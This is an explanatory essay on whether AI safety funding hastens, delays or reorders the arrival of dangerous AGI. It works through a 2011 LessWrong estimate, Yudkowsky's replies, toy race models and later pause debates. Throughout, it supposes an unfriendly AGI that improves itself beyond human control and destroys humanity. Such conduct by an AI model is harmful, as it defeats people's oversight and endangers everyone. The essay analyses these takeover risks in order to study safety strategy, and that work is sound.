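# Does money spent on AI safety bring dangerous AI closer, postpone it, or change what comes first?

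## The question and the 2011 calculation that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as people across most intellectual work. Some people who expect AGI fear that a badly designed system could kill everyone, and they devote money and careers to preventing this. Safety work includes research, persuasion and institution-building that aim to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Capability work makes AI systems able to do more. The two are hard to separate, because the same people often do both and because warning people how powerful AGI could become can also attract them to building it. A donor who pays for safety work may therefore also hasten or delay the arrival of dangerous AI.

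Such a donor can try to buy a safety culture. In workplace safety, EBSCO's reference article *Safety culture* defines this as an organisation's collective attitudes, values and behaviour towards safety and risk. Among people who build AI, it means the habit of taking catastrophic risk seriously enough to change what they build. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post introducing a preprint on the subject, argues that where people do not care about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, as they did when car companies cheated on emissions tests.

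A donor wants to know the marginal effect of the money, meaning the difference that one more dollar or researcher makes, given what others would do anyway. If a university would have hired a safety researcher without the grant, the grant has bought no additional safety research, however good the researcher's papers are. The marginal effect can also differ greatly from the average effect. A hundred papers might change a field while the next one adds nothing, or the first fifty might have no effect and the next fifty might change the field.

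### Sooner, later, or in a different order

Money spent on AI safety could bring dangerous AI closer, postpone it, or change what comes first. To distinguish these effects, suppose that without this money, companies would build a dangerous AGI in 20 years and researchers would take 30 years to find a safe way to build AGI.

A campaign that holds the companies up for five years postpones the dangerous system to year 25. Everyone gets five more years of life, but the system still arrives five years before the safe method. A research programme that brings the safe method forward to year 19 doesn't delay the companies, but it makes the safe method arrive first, and in this story the order of arrival determines whether people survive. Safety work might also shorten the timeline (the expected date of arrival) by making AI more useful or by drawing talent and money into the field. If it brings the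 dangerous system forward to year 15 and the safe method only to year 25, people lose five years and gain nothing. If it brings the safe method forward to year 14 instead, the world faces dangerous AI sooner but is still better off.

A delay of more than ten years would also change the order, which is why people so often talk about delaying dangerous AI as though it were the same as making AI safe. Whether the two are the same depends on what happens to the safe method during the delay.

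Michael Aird draws a related distinction among three reasons for wanting a risky technology to come later: ordering, gradualness and distance from now. Ordering means having certain protections in place first, such as good screening of DNA orders before cheap benchtop DNA printers arrive. Someone who cares only about ordering doesn't value delay for its own sake, and would consider arrival in 5 years as good as arrival in 50 if the protection were equally likely to come first.

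Gradualness means development in many small steps, which gives people warnings and time to work on the risks once they have a decent picture of what the technology will look like. Distance from now covers the other benefits of extra years, such as new laws and norms, or protective work nobody has thought of yet. Distance is a less targeted protection than getting one named safeguard ready first, but it is also less brittle because it doesn't depend on picking the right safeguard.

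These aims can conflict. If AI software stalls for a decade while computer chips keep improving, the eventual software breakthrough will have a lot of unused computing power to run on, and progress may come in a jump. The delay would increase distance but reduce gradualness. The aims also call for different spending. A donor who cares about ordering speeds up work on protection, a policy known as differential technological development, or tries to arrange for capability work to slow whenever safety work falls behind. A donor who cares about gradualness might press developers to slow down after a breakthrough. Slowing the whole field makes sense in itself only if the aim is distance.

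### One researcher and a hundred papers

The estimate that started the argument appeared in June 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, in a post by jimrandomh titled *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. The estimate included no dates. He and others had spent an evening at a workshop, the Rationality Minicamp, looking for ways to reduce the risk from AI and trying to work out what each would achieve per dollar. A commenter soon added that a couple of participants had drafted the model, and that the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit then at the centre of this work, did not advocate it.

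The model makes two assumptions. The first is that any AGI will result from a key insight by one researcher, who is equally likely to be anyone in the field. The second is that humanity will survive if and only if that researcher is careful about safety. The probability of surviving an AGI therefore equals the share of researchers who are careful. Each researcher persuaded to be careful raises that probability by the same amount, so a donor only has to consider how many researchers each dollar persuades.

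On persuasion, jimrandomh divided researchers by how hard they were to convince. A few blog posts had already convinced some. Others would change their minds only if somebody who cared about the subject befriended them for years. He thought a large group in between would be convinced if machine learning and computer science journals carried plenty of good safety papers by many different authors. Those papers did not exist, and no organisation had the staff or money to produce them in quantity, so he concluded that spending was far from the point of diminishing returns.

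The sum needs three inputs. *A* is the probability that someone creates an AI, which he set at 10%. *R* is the fraction of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, which he set at 30%. *C* is the cost of one really good paper, for which he used $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The reduction in risk per dollar is then

A × R / (100 × C) = 0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × 100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

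(He typed the formula without the brackets, which taken literally would multiply by the cost of a paper, but his result matches the formula with brackets.) The calculation may be easier to follow for the programme as a whole. A hundred papers cost $10 million and convert 30% of the field, which removes 30% of a 10% risk, or three percentage points.

To convert reduced risk into lives saved, jimrandomh counted only the roughly 7 billion people then alive and left out future generations. He arrived at "a little over two expected lives saved per dollar", an expected life being one life multiplied by the probability of saving it. But 3 × 10⁻⁹ times 7 × 10⁹ is 21, about ten times his figure. Calculating for the whole programme also gives 21, since three percent of 7 billion people is 210 million expected lives, for $10 million. None of the commenters pointed out the error, and *Safety Culture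 and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* still carried the wrong figure on LessWrong in January 2026.

The slip understated jimrandomh's case, and correcting it lowers the price per life from about 48 cents to about 5. He wrote that the result was so enormous that he was instantly suspicious of it. Promoting safety research would stop being an extraordinarily good deal, he wrote, only if he had missed a further penalty of at least 1,000, and he could not find one. Dividing his two lives per dollar by 1,000 gives a price of about $480 a life. With the corrected figure of 21 lives per dollar, the penalty would have to be 10,000 to reach the same price.

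He listed some omissions. Research happens in groups, and he could not tell whether accounting for that would raise or lower his estimate. A safety culture might develop on its own before AGI, which would shrink the marginal effect, although a young field is easier to influence than an old one. He ended by resolving to write about AI safety and, if he ever became very rich, to give money to the Singularity Institute.

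### What the commenters disputed

The first objection to the 10% was about what it measured. jimrandomh had defined *A* as the probability that someone creates an AI, but then set it to "a 10% current AI risk", which sounds like the probability of a disaster. One commenter objected that the formula needs the narrower probability of an AI that would wipe out humanity if its makers took no precautions, but spare humanity if they did. An AGI that would be harmless anyway, or that would kill everyone however careful its makers were, adds nothing to the value of persuasion.

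The ambiguity does little harm within the model, which assumes that every careless AGI is fatal, every careful one is safe, and hardly anyone is careful yet. It matters once those assumptions are dropped. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, half of all carelessly built AGIs would be fatal, and precautions would have prevented one fatal case in five. Then *A* should be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%, which is a tenth of the chance of creating AGI. The same commenter complained that the post gave no argument for 10%. To show that the figure was arbitrary, the commenter proposed an equally unsupported 0.000001%, at which digging wells in Africa would save more lives per dollar, and asked why anyone should prefer 10%.

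A second dispute concerned the random draw. A commenter who had raised the problem at the workshop argued that safety and speed trade off against each other, and that commercial or military competition would push developers to give up a good deal of safety. Reckless projects would then tend to finish first, so picking the winner at random overstates careful researchers' chances. If 30 of every 100 researchers are careful and all have the same chance of getting to AGI first, a careful researcher wins 30% of the time. That figure drops to 12.5% if each careless researcher is three times as likely to win as each careful one, and to about 4% if each is ten times as likely. When careful researchers are rare, a tenfold disadvantage removes nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of converting a careless researcher into a careful one.

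The same commenter found it "fairly heroic" to assume that a careful researcher always succeeds in making the AI safe. There might be simple precautions that any concerned project could adopt, but nobody should count on that. If there were, any group able to build AGI would presumably adopt them on its own once it saw that it was making real progress, and the donor's money would have changed little. Persuasion therefore has a large marginal effect only when the problem is moderately difficult, so that a concerned researcher can solve it but an unconcerned one would not bother to.

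Researchers may also believe in a risk without acting on it. The commenter who had disowned the model on the Singularity Institute's behalf did not expect anything near a 30% gain in safety from convincing 30% of researchers that risk matters, since avoiding a disaster also takes sanity and know-how. Another commenter thought people tend to imagine that all the converts are like the most committed ones, when 30% is plausible only for a weaker sort of conversion, in which researchers agree that safety is very important but carry on much as before. A commenter defending the model said that being safety-conscious meant something like handing the whole project over to specialists in safe design, not spending a few extra days on checks before switching the machine on. That definition makes the assumption of survival more credible but the 30% much less so, because few journal articles persuade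 a scientist to give away the discovery of a lifetime.

The papers also drew some scepticism. One commenter struggled to imagine a hundred of them, and asked what an eleventh would add after ten variations on the message that AGI is dangerous, particularly if the same organisation had paid for them all. Someone replied that papers can convey the message indirectly, for example by analysing the stability of a way of giving an AI its goals, or by designing a fake network connection for testing an AI. Another commenter thought it ridiculous to count papers without regard to quality, since one excellent paper could be worth a thousand good ones.

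The calculation's price of $100,000 was the cost of a year of a student's time, which does not always yield a really good paper. A commenter called Carl compared this with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that also worked on AI risk, where a postdoctoral researcher cost the same per year: about $200,000 for two years, including overheads and travel. But the thread also contained a guess that the institute had to make two or three hires to get one researcher of the standard and focus that donors had in mind. A progress report on the papers that the Singularity Institute had planned in 2010 described long delays, a journal issue and a conference that fell through, and an outside author who never delivered. A useful paper therefore probably cost several times the figure in the calculation, though this dispute is minor compared with the others.

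Few commenters defended the idea that a lone researcher would build AGI, or that building it would depend on a key insight. One noted that companies build large systems, so the people to persuade are the managers and directors who decide what a system is for. If AGI comes from steady improvement on known problems, with gradually diminishing returns, no single person ever determines the world's fate, and persuading any one person achieves much less. Someone conceded in reply that most of the gains would vanish in that case and proposed estimating the odds that zero, one or several key insights remained, but nobody attempted the estimate.

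### The price after corrections

One commenter, GuySrinivasan, did put numbers on the objections, while calling the numbers crazy. The comment contains two discounts, which together cover most of what the original model left out.

The starting point for one discount is that a careful researcher who has the key insight to AGI does not thereby have Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AGI that is stably built to do what is good for people. The researcher has to hold back and work on the harder problem, and meanwhile somebody else may have the same insight. GuySrinivasan imagined three situations:

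- With 1% probability, nobody else would think of the idea before Friendly AI is ready.
- With 10% probability, there is an even chance that somebody else thinks of it in time to get there first.
- With 89% probability, it is an idea whose time has come. Converting its first discoverer gains a couple of years, converting each of the next two gains a year, and converting later ones gains months. The comment values these gains as a fraction of 50 years.

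The three contributions, in the same order, are 0.02, 0.065 and 0.048, which add up to 0.133. GuySrinivasan then allowed a 25% chance that Friendly AI is vastly harder than ordinary AGI and a 10% chance that it is impossible. In those cases only the 0.02 survives, and the discount becomes 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.65 × 0.133 = 0.0935. (The contributions of 0.02 and 0.065 are somewhat higher than the probabilities beside them would suggest, and the comment does not account for the gap. With 0.01 and 0.05 in their place the discount would be about 0.074.)

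The other discount reflects how careful the convinced researchers become. GuySrinivasan supposed that, of the researchers whom the papers convince, 2% become careful enough for their concern to work half the time, 10% enough for it to work one time in ten, and the remaining 88% only enough for it to work one time in a hundred. The average is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.01, or about 0.03. One adjustment went in the other direction, because once 30% of a field takes safety seriously, the view stops being eccentric and the share might grow to 80%. GuySrinivasan valued that at a factor of about 1.5, and even the full ratio of 80 to 30 is less than three.

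Nobody in the thread used these discounts to calculate a price per life. Multiplying 0.0935 by 0.03 gives about 0.0028, so the corrected estimate is roughly 1/360 of the original, down from 21 lives per dollar to 0.059, or about $17 a life. This treats the two discounts as independent, but they may overlap, since researchers who care more would presumably also hold back for longer.

Seventeen dollars a life would still be remarkably cheap. Two of the other objections, a tenfold handicap for careful projects and a threefold rise in the cost of useful research, bring the price to about $500. The total penalty is then a factor of a little over 10,000, and the price is almost exactly the one at which, by jimrandomh's own test, the case stops being extraordinary. He could not find a penalty that large, but four or five objections in the comments under his post combine to produce it, though none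 looked fatal alone.

All these prices keep the 10% fixed. Since the estimate is proportional to *A*, any change in it passes straight through to the price:

| Value of *A* | Cost per expected life, original inputs | Cost with GuySrinivasan's two discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 cents | $17 |
| 1% | 48 cents | $170 |
| 0.1% | $4.80 | $1,700 |
| 0.000001% | $480,000 | $170 million |

The discounts change the price by a factor of 360, while the two values of *A* that people in the thread proposed differ by a factor of ten million. Nothing in the post or the comments helps to choose between those values. Whether safety research looks like a bargain therefore depends on whether the reader already believes that AGI is a serious danger, and very little on journal papers or graduate students.

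An estimate of this kind still shows which inputs are worth arguing about. An error of a factor of three in the price of a paper would not matter, but the case could fail if too few converts act on their beliefs. The estimate can also help compare strategies, because when two estimates share a bias, their ratio is more trustworthy than either. The commenter who thought the model too generous to persuasion added that many of the same assumptions also overrate the alternative of a small team building a safe AGI itself. But the thread never made such a comparison. When one participant asked whether anyone had run similar numbers for worldwide regulation of AI research, or for spending the money directly on building Friendly AI, nobody gave any figures.

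The formula cannot produce a negative number, so the estimate cannot show whether the money does harm. Each input is a probability, a fraction or a cost, which makes zero the worst possible result. Yet several commenters described ways safety spending could backfire. Loud warnings about danger might attract the military, and careful teams that slow down might leave the field to unscrupulous ones. Carl warned that bad work with a lot of publicity can damage a young field's reputation and make outsiders less willing to join it. A five percent chance of backfiring would hardly matter if the benefit were certain, but after GuySrinivasan's discounts the expected benefit is about a quarter of one percent of the original model's estimate. A small probability of serious harm can outweigh a benefit that small. One commenter concluded that a simple model by very smart people, checked by other smart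 people, can still be wrong by many orders of magnitude. That is fair, but it may understate the problem, since mistaking harm for benefit is worse than overestimating a real benefit by any amount.

The $10 million estimate is also an average, not a marginal estimate as the post's title suggests, because it divides the effect of a hundred papers evenly among all the dollars that pay for them. If researchers in a field change their minds only once a critical mass of respectable work exists, funding three papers and then stopping has no effect, while funding the last few papers needed produces nearly all of it.

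The original model's most important omission is dates. It assumes that humanity survives if a careful researcher reaches AGI, and it considers nothing after that point. Only GuySrinivasan's discount for being overtaken accounts for what happens later. After that discount, about two-thirds of the remaining value comes from the 11% of cases in which a careful discoverer may have a long enough lead for Friendly AI to arrive first. In the other 89%, the money produces a delay averaging less than three years. Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, replied under the post that persuading academics could achieve only delay.

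## Yudkowsky's reply: persuading researchers buys time

The estimate assumes that a safe AI follows once a careful researcher has the key insight. In a comment on *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, Yudkowsky replied that even a careful researcher would have to solve an open technical problem to build a safe AI. If caring were enough, he wrote, he would be putting practically all his effort into publicity and academic outreach instead of assembling a team to solve that problem. He had not been at the meeting that produced the estimate, and it worried him a little that nobody there had corrected what he considered an obvious basic mistake.

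### Why concern is not enough

As Yudkowsky described it, Friendly AI has to remain stable while it improves itself, have goals its makers understand, and do what they actually wanted. An AGI built by trial and error needs none of this. Its makers can keep adding whatever makes it more capable until it improves itself beyond anyone's control. The two designs may have so little technology in common that a researcher close to building the unsafe one has no head start on the safe one, and may not be good enough to build it at all.

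Persuasion can still remove a false belief. In the draft of a book chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that not knowing how to build a Friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, provided the builders know that they don't know. Catastrophe would most obviously come from people who wrongly believe their AI will be friendly. A researcher who loses that belief can either retire from AGI work or start again on a harder problem. Yudkowsky thought retirement might be the best anyone could hope for.

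Even retirement is a lot to ask of researchers. They lose nothing by expressing concern about safety, but giving up an exciting idea may end their careers. In his autobiographical essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that his younger self had not said "stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, mostly because he could not bear to give up saying that he was ready to start coding. Developers who have promised investors returns within five years have a further reason to carry on.

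One commenter doubted that people smart enough to build a world-conquering AGI could miss the danger. Another replied that concern for safety is poorly correlated with the ability to work safely, and that AGI researchers who knew the risks would still probably not think deeply enough to start on a solution. On either view, a donor would achieve little by warning them.

Yudkowsky was writing about individual researchers, but concern may have even less effect on results inside a company. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a later forum post, lists ways this could happen. Managers can promote people with convenient views, or fund safety teams according to how much they add to profits. Employees can sort themselves into teams that share their beliefs and rarely talk to other teams. The post offers these as possibilities, not as findings about any particular company,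 so they show only that employees can be sincerely worried without changing what their employer builds.

### Dealing through the deck

If a campaign persuades the researcher who would otherwise have destroyed the world to retire, the next researcher in line does it instead. If the campaign persuades that one too, there is a third. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck in which the ace of spades is the AGI that destroys the world and the ace of hearts is Friendly AI. The dealing continues until the ace of spades turns up, unless the people working on Friendly AI finish first. "All academic persuasion does is buy time," he concluded, and he expected to gain little time for the effort.

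Yudkowsky's card image implies that persuasion achieves a little more than he concludes. Suppose a shuffled deck has five deadly cards, one ace of hearts and any number of harmless cards. The chance that the ace comes up before all the deadly cards is one in six. Adding harmless cards lengthens the wait without changing that chance. But persuading a researcher to retire turns a deadly card into a harmless one, which raises the chance to one in five. Persuasion would gain only time if the deck had no ace. If there is an ace, the value of the time depends on how fast somebody is solving the harder problem.

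A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that unsafe projects together have a 5% chance per year of building AGI, and safe projects a 1% chance. Each figure is a hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the unsafe rate *u* and the safe rate *s*, and assume that whichever kind of AGI comes first settles the outcome. In any short period the chances of an unsafe and a safe success are in the ratio *u* to *s*, so the chance that the first success is a safe one is

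s / (s + u) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 16.7%.

The average wait for the first AGI of either kind is 1/(*s* + *u*), or 16.7 years. Nobody has measured these rates, and they serve only to compare what persuaded researchers might do. In this example, a campaign persuades 30% of the unsafe researchers, the share in the 2011 estimate, and *u* falls by 30% as a result.

| What the 30% do | *u* per year | *s* per year | Chance a safe AGI comes first | Average wait for the first AGI |
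|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 5% | 1% | 16.7% | 16.7 years |
| Retire | 3.5% | 1% | 22.2% | 22.2 years |
| Switch to safe work, a tenth as productive | 3.5% | 1.15% | 24.7% | 21.5 years |
| Switch to safe work, fully productive | 3.5% | 2.5% | 41.7% | 16.7 years |

(The percentages and the years match in the first two rows only because *s* is 1%.)

If the converts switch to Friendly AI and remain fully productive, the chance that the first AGI is safe rises by 25 percentage points, which changes what is likely to come first without postponing it. If they retire instead, AGI arrives five and a half years later and the chance that it is safe rises by about 5.5 points. Yudkowsky's doubts about whether an AGI researcher would be any good at Friendly AI matter a great deal, because at a tenth of their former productivity, the converts add only 2.5 points by switching instead of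 retiring.

Safe work is scarcer in this example. Because *u* is five times as large as *s*, adding a little to *s* improves the odds five times as much as taking the same amount off *u*. A convert who is a fifth as productive in safe work as in the old job therefore does about as much good through the new work as by leaving the old job.

If nobody is making progress on Friendly AI, *s* is zero and Yudkowsky's conclusion holds exactly. When 30% of the unsafe researchers retire, the average wait for the dangerous AGI grows from 20 years to 28.6, and the chance that a safe one comes first stays at zero. The delay is still worth a lot, because it gives everyone more than eight extra years of life on average.

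jimrandomh answered that the workshop had discussed all this, and that these complications did make his model overestimate the benefit, though not by whole orders of magnitude. The two-rate model shows when he would be right. His original model has the 30% of converts removing 30% of the danger. If they retire, the chance that an unsafe AGI comes first falls from 83.3% to 77.8%, which removes only 6.7% of the danger. The original figure is then too high by a factor of 4.5, and jimrandomh has a point. With *s* at 0.1% a year it is too high by a factor of 36, and as *s* approaches zero the factor grows without limit. Much of the disagreement between the two men therefore concerns how fast anybody was going to solve Friendly AI.

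The benefit can also vanish if warnings about AGI's power draw new people into building it. Retirement leaves 70 of every 100 unsafe researchers at work, so 30 newcomers, a 43% increase, would cancel the effect. So would employers filling all the vacant posts. The benefit is harder to cancel when researchers switch to safe work instead of retiring. If they are fully productive there, the remaining unsafe workforce would have to grow to more than three and a half times its size before the odds fell back to 16.7%.

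### When the next project is close behind

The two-rate model probably overstates the delay from retiring an unsafe project, because it treats each project's success as independent of the others. In the model, when one unsafe project stops, the wait for another averages 20 years. In practice, scientists publish, change jobs and read each other's papers, so when one group is about to succeed, several others are usually not far behind.

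In a different model, all projects share their progress and each trails the one ahead by a fixed gap, say two years. If the leading project would finish in year 20, persuading it to stop delays the dangerous AGI until year 22. If the safe method is due in year 30, as in the earlier example, the dangerous AGI still comes first. The delay changes the order only if the safe method arrives between years 20 and 22. If the safe method is equally likely to arrive at any time between year 10 and year 50, the chance of that is 5%.

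GuySrinivasan's guesses about an idea whose time has come have the same structure, with gaps that shrink from a couple of years to months. By those guesses, persuading three leaders in a row would gain about four years and, under the same assumption about the safe method, have a 10% chance of changing the order.

But a campaign can't choose to persuade exactly the leaders. Suppose each project independently has a chance *p* of stopping when it reaches the brink of AGI. On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) projects stop before one goes ahead. If the projects are separate and there is no safe work, each stop delays AGI by 20 years. If they share progress, each stop delays it only by the gap to the next project.

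| Share of projects that would stop | Average delay, separate projects | Average delay, shared progress and two-year gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.6 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 20 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 180 years | 18 years |
| 99% | about 2,000 years | about 200 years |

The same campaign gains more than eight years in one world and ten months in the other. The commenter who had raised the trade-off between safety and speed argued similarly in the thread that unless almost all researchers stop, the result is only a modest delay until someone unconcerned succeeds. The large figures at the bottom of the table assume an endless queue of projects and far more agreement than anyone has achieved, but they show that the benefit of persuasion grows steeply as the last holdouts are persuaded.

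The length of the gap for AGI is uncertain. The same commenter pointed to nuclear weapons, which the first five powers acquired in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, with gaps of three to eight years. The commenter added that near-simultaneous discovery is also common in science and technology, which would make the gap a matter of months. Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent for persuading researchers to stop, because the later programmes knew from the first explosion that a bomb was possible. If the first power had stopped quietly, the second might have taken longer.

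The commenter brought up the gap because a long one also gives a leading project that finds a powerful but risky design time to make it safe before the next project catches up. With a two-year gap, a careful leader can succeed if that work takes eighteen months, but not if it takes five years. Persuading the leader to be careful is then worth more than persuading it to retire, if the remaining problem can be solved within the gap, but Yudkowsky thought it was far too large for that.

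### What else persuasion might achieve

Several commenters accepted that persuading AGI researchers to hesitate would gain little, but argued that persuasion should be judged by its other benefits. One wrote that the main benefit of convincing mainstream academics is that some will start to work on Friendly AI. Universities employ far more clever people than the Singularity Institute could ever hire, the commenter argued, and already pay them to think about whatever interests them. If researchers could make useful incremental progress on interesting questions, only a very large drawback could outweigh the gain from getting academics to work on them. jimrandomh agreed that academics could do much of the missing research if they thought the work worthwhile.

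In the two-rate model, this reply moves people from the row where they retire towards the rows where they switch. That may understate the gain, because academics who had never worked on AGI could also join. The reply is the best answer to Yudkowsky in the thread, and his image of the cards already leaves room for it. But it depends on whether Friendly AI can be divided into pieces that many people can work on at once. If the problem needs a rare kind of ability, or a long series of insights that build on one another, a hundred ordinary academics may not speed it up much.

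Others saw persuasion as a step towards the team that Yudkowsky wanted to assemble. One commenter accepted that somebody had to go ahead with Friendly AI, but pointed out that persuading academics might bring the project money and some of the best minds. Another thought that convincing people to take the problem seriously might even be an essential first step. On this view, a donor who funds outreach also helps research, but the outreach should aim at possible recruits and funders, who may not be the researchers closest to AGI.

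One commenter agreed that scattered converts would delay the inevitable only a little, if at all, but thought the field might be influenced more systematically if AI researchers generally regarded AGI as being like a bomb that could blow up the universe. The commenter could not say how, and didn't think such a consensus looked achievable. Because builders depend on colleagues, funders and employers, a consensus might leave the remaining enthusiasts without money or staff, rather than just removing one person from a project as a lone convert does. Another participant thought that if AGI was a long way off, a safety message could still influence the directions that current and future graduate students took, but that influencing people would be much less useful if AGI was coming soon.

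The thread also raised the objection that Yudkowsky's argument applied to his own plan. If caring isn't enough for one careful researcher to get a safe AI, it may not be enough for one careful institute. The Singularity Institute's Friendly AI team then had two members, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, and its chance of success seemed to depend mostly on recruiting others. One participant observed that the institute had little experience of writing code or machine learning applications. The reply was that coding errors would more likely stop the AI from working at all than cause a catastrophe, and that mistakes in the basic design were the greater danger.

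Some commenters looked for features that would make any team safer. One was a willingness to slow down or reverse course after finding a powerful but overly risky design, where a typical project would continue out of inertia or publish the data for others to use. Another was secrecy, since leaks shorten a team's lead over the next project. But outsiders can't judge a perfectly secret team on anything else, so donors would have to trust it. These concerns don't make the small team a bad bet compared with persuasion, since both depend on someone solving the harder problem before an unsafe project finishes, though persuasion also has some effect on how many unsafe projects there are.

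### How Yudkowsky's view of delay changed

Yudkowsky had already sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate in a chapter he drafted in 2006, published in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* as Yudkowsky (2008). One group with enough money can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. He classed speeding up a desirable technology as local, and slowing down a dangerous one as majoritarian and difficult. He thought that halting a dangerous technology tends to require unanimous agreement that can't be reached. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

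A majority is enough only if a single defector can't cause a global catastrophe, and Yudkowsky expected that with AI a single defector probably could. He thought the first AI to cross some threshold of intelligence would most likely determine everything afterwards, so he planned to make sure that the first one was Friendly. The chapter uses the deck of cards to dismiss the idea of building AIs that deliberately stay below a certain level of ability. Unless such AIs can stop more powerful ones from appearing, they don't affect the outcome, and more cards are dealt. The same is true of the retired researcher of 2011, who does no harm but doesn't stop anyone else from doing it.

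Two years after the comment, Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) put a much higher value on time. He expected a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI to decide the outcome. He thought Friendly AI needed more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, work that extra people can't speed up much. Developers can more easily assemble an unfriendly AI from many parts, with many people working at once and plenty of computing power. A richer world has more of both, so economic growth should help the unfriendly side more. He would have preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

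Growth that multiplies *s* and *u* equally shortens the wait for AGI without changing the odds that a safe one comes first. Yudkowsky claims that growth multiplies *u* by more. If it raised *u* by 20% and *s* by 10%, the chance that a safe AGI came first would fall from 16.7% to 15.5%. The claim also bears on the 2011 thread. If Friendly AI needs a long sequence of insights, newly persuaded academics will help less than the commenters hoped, and the years gained by persuading researchers will matter more than Yudkowsky's dismissive tone suggested.

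Wei Dai, commenting on the 2013 post, gave an example in which unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units of unfriendly work and 1 unit of Friendly work a year. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Wei Dai's point was that faster growth leaves less time for something to change. But in both cases researchers have completed only 100 of the 2,000 units of Friendly work when unfriendly AI arrives, so the additional 65 years help only if people use them to shift effort towards safety.

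Yudkowsky thought they would, because the movement of people concerned about such risks was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, considered this the strongest single argument that economic growth might be bad, but pointed out that the movement might also grow faster in a richer world. owencb guessed, without being sure, that the movement would speed up by less than the economy did.

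Paul Christiano, another participant, was far more sceptical. He broke Yudkowsky's case into five claims, including that relevant AI work was already under way, that the outcome depended mainly on having a theory of stable goals, and that this theory was slow to develop because its steps had to come one after another. He gave each claim at most an even chance of being true, and all five together less than 1%. He also expected growth to improve education and public reasoning, which would make people more likely to delay a dangerous AI when they should. Yudkowsky replied that a long enough list of necessary steps can make any event look improbable, even one that has already happened. He admitted that the claims about theory were the weak point of his case, but he thought the opposite view, that Friendly AI gains more from many people working in parallel, was even weaker.

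It also matters whether research slows along with the economy. A commenter, Kawoomba, noted that a cold war between China and the United States would reduce growth while speeding up research on military technology. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the economy that almost any other effect can outweigh the effect of growth. He never recommended trying to slow the economy, and in a note added to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* he expected such efforts to have very small effects and considered many of them risky.

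His practical plan had hardly changed. In October 2013 he and Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was now called, discussed its strategy with three sceptics, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the published transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of giving a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world some results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked from the ground up with far more concern for safety than any existing one, though it didn't have to be MIRI's own.

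Steinhardt questioned the need to start from the ground up. He said that the more technical safety work researchers do in advance, the later developers can add safety to a project. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because the developers have to care from the beginning. If he is right, a persuaded AGI researcher may not have to retire or start over, and an early step in the 2011 comment's reasoning fails. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked why an AI containing a vision system that nobody fully understood would necessarily be dangerous.

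Yudkowsky conceded that he was basically happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm for vision into a Friendly AI, since the algorithm would make no decisions about what to do. But he doubted that anyone could take a large system built without regard to safety and fit a safe overall design on top of it. The participants did not settle the question, and they had no general-purpose AI systems to test it on.

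By 2023 Yudkowsky had turned to the strategy he had once thought impossible. An open letter that March called for AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, wrote that this was better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter's request was too modest. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions, and he wanted nuclear-armed countries to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if the halt required it.

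Yudkowsky still believed that a builder's good intentions would not make an AI safe, and that if one developer stopped, another would carry on. But he had lost confidence that anyone would solve the harder problem in time. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he wrote that the world was not ready and not on track to become much readier. According to Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, his pessimism has remained stable since 2022, including in the book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven.

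The two-rate model helps explain why Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was too short. If all unsafe work stops for half a year while safe work continues at 1% a year, the chance that a safe AGI comes first rises from 16.7% to 17.1%. A 30-year halt would raise it to 38%. His demand for no exceptions makes more sense if projects share progress. If they are separate, a permanent halt that missed a tenth of the unsafe work would still give a safe AGI a two-in-three chance of coming first. But if progress is shared and the exempt project is only two years behind the leader, the halt delays unsafe AGI by two years.

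## Models in which developers respond to safety work

In the two-rate model, persuasion can take people away from unsafe projects, but the model assumes that the developers who remain never react to progress on safety. A real company with a better way to control its systems might build or release something more powerful than it would otherwise have dared to, which is known as risk compensation. It might also cut its own safety budget because outsiders have already done the work, which economists call crowding out. Either response reduces what a donor's money achieves, and in some models the money ends up doing harm.

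Developers can respond to safety work only if they make their decisions after it. If a lab has already decided what to release, and outside researchers then find a way to make that system safer, their work can only reduce the danger. If the researchers publish first, the lab can take their results into account when it decides. The economist Philip Trammell observes in *Notes on risk compensation* that people choosing a career in safety often reason as though they acted last. He thinks this is partly right, because others take time to adjust, but he also thinks they eventually do.

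### A lab that chooses how far to go

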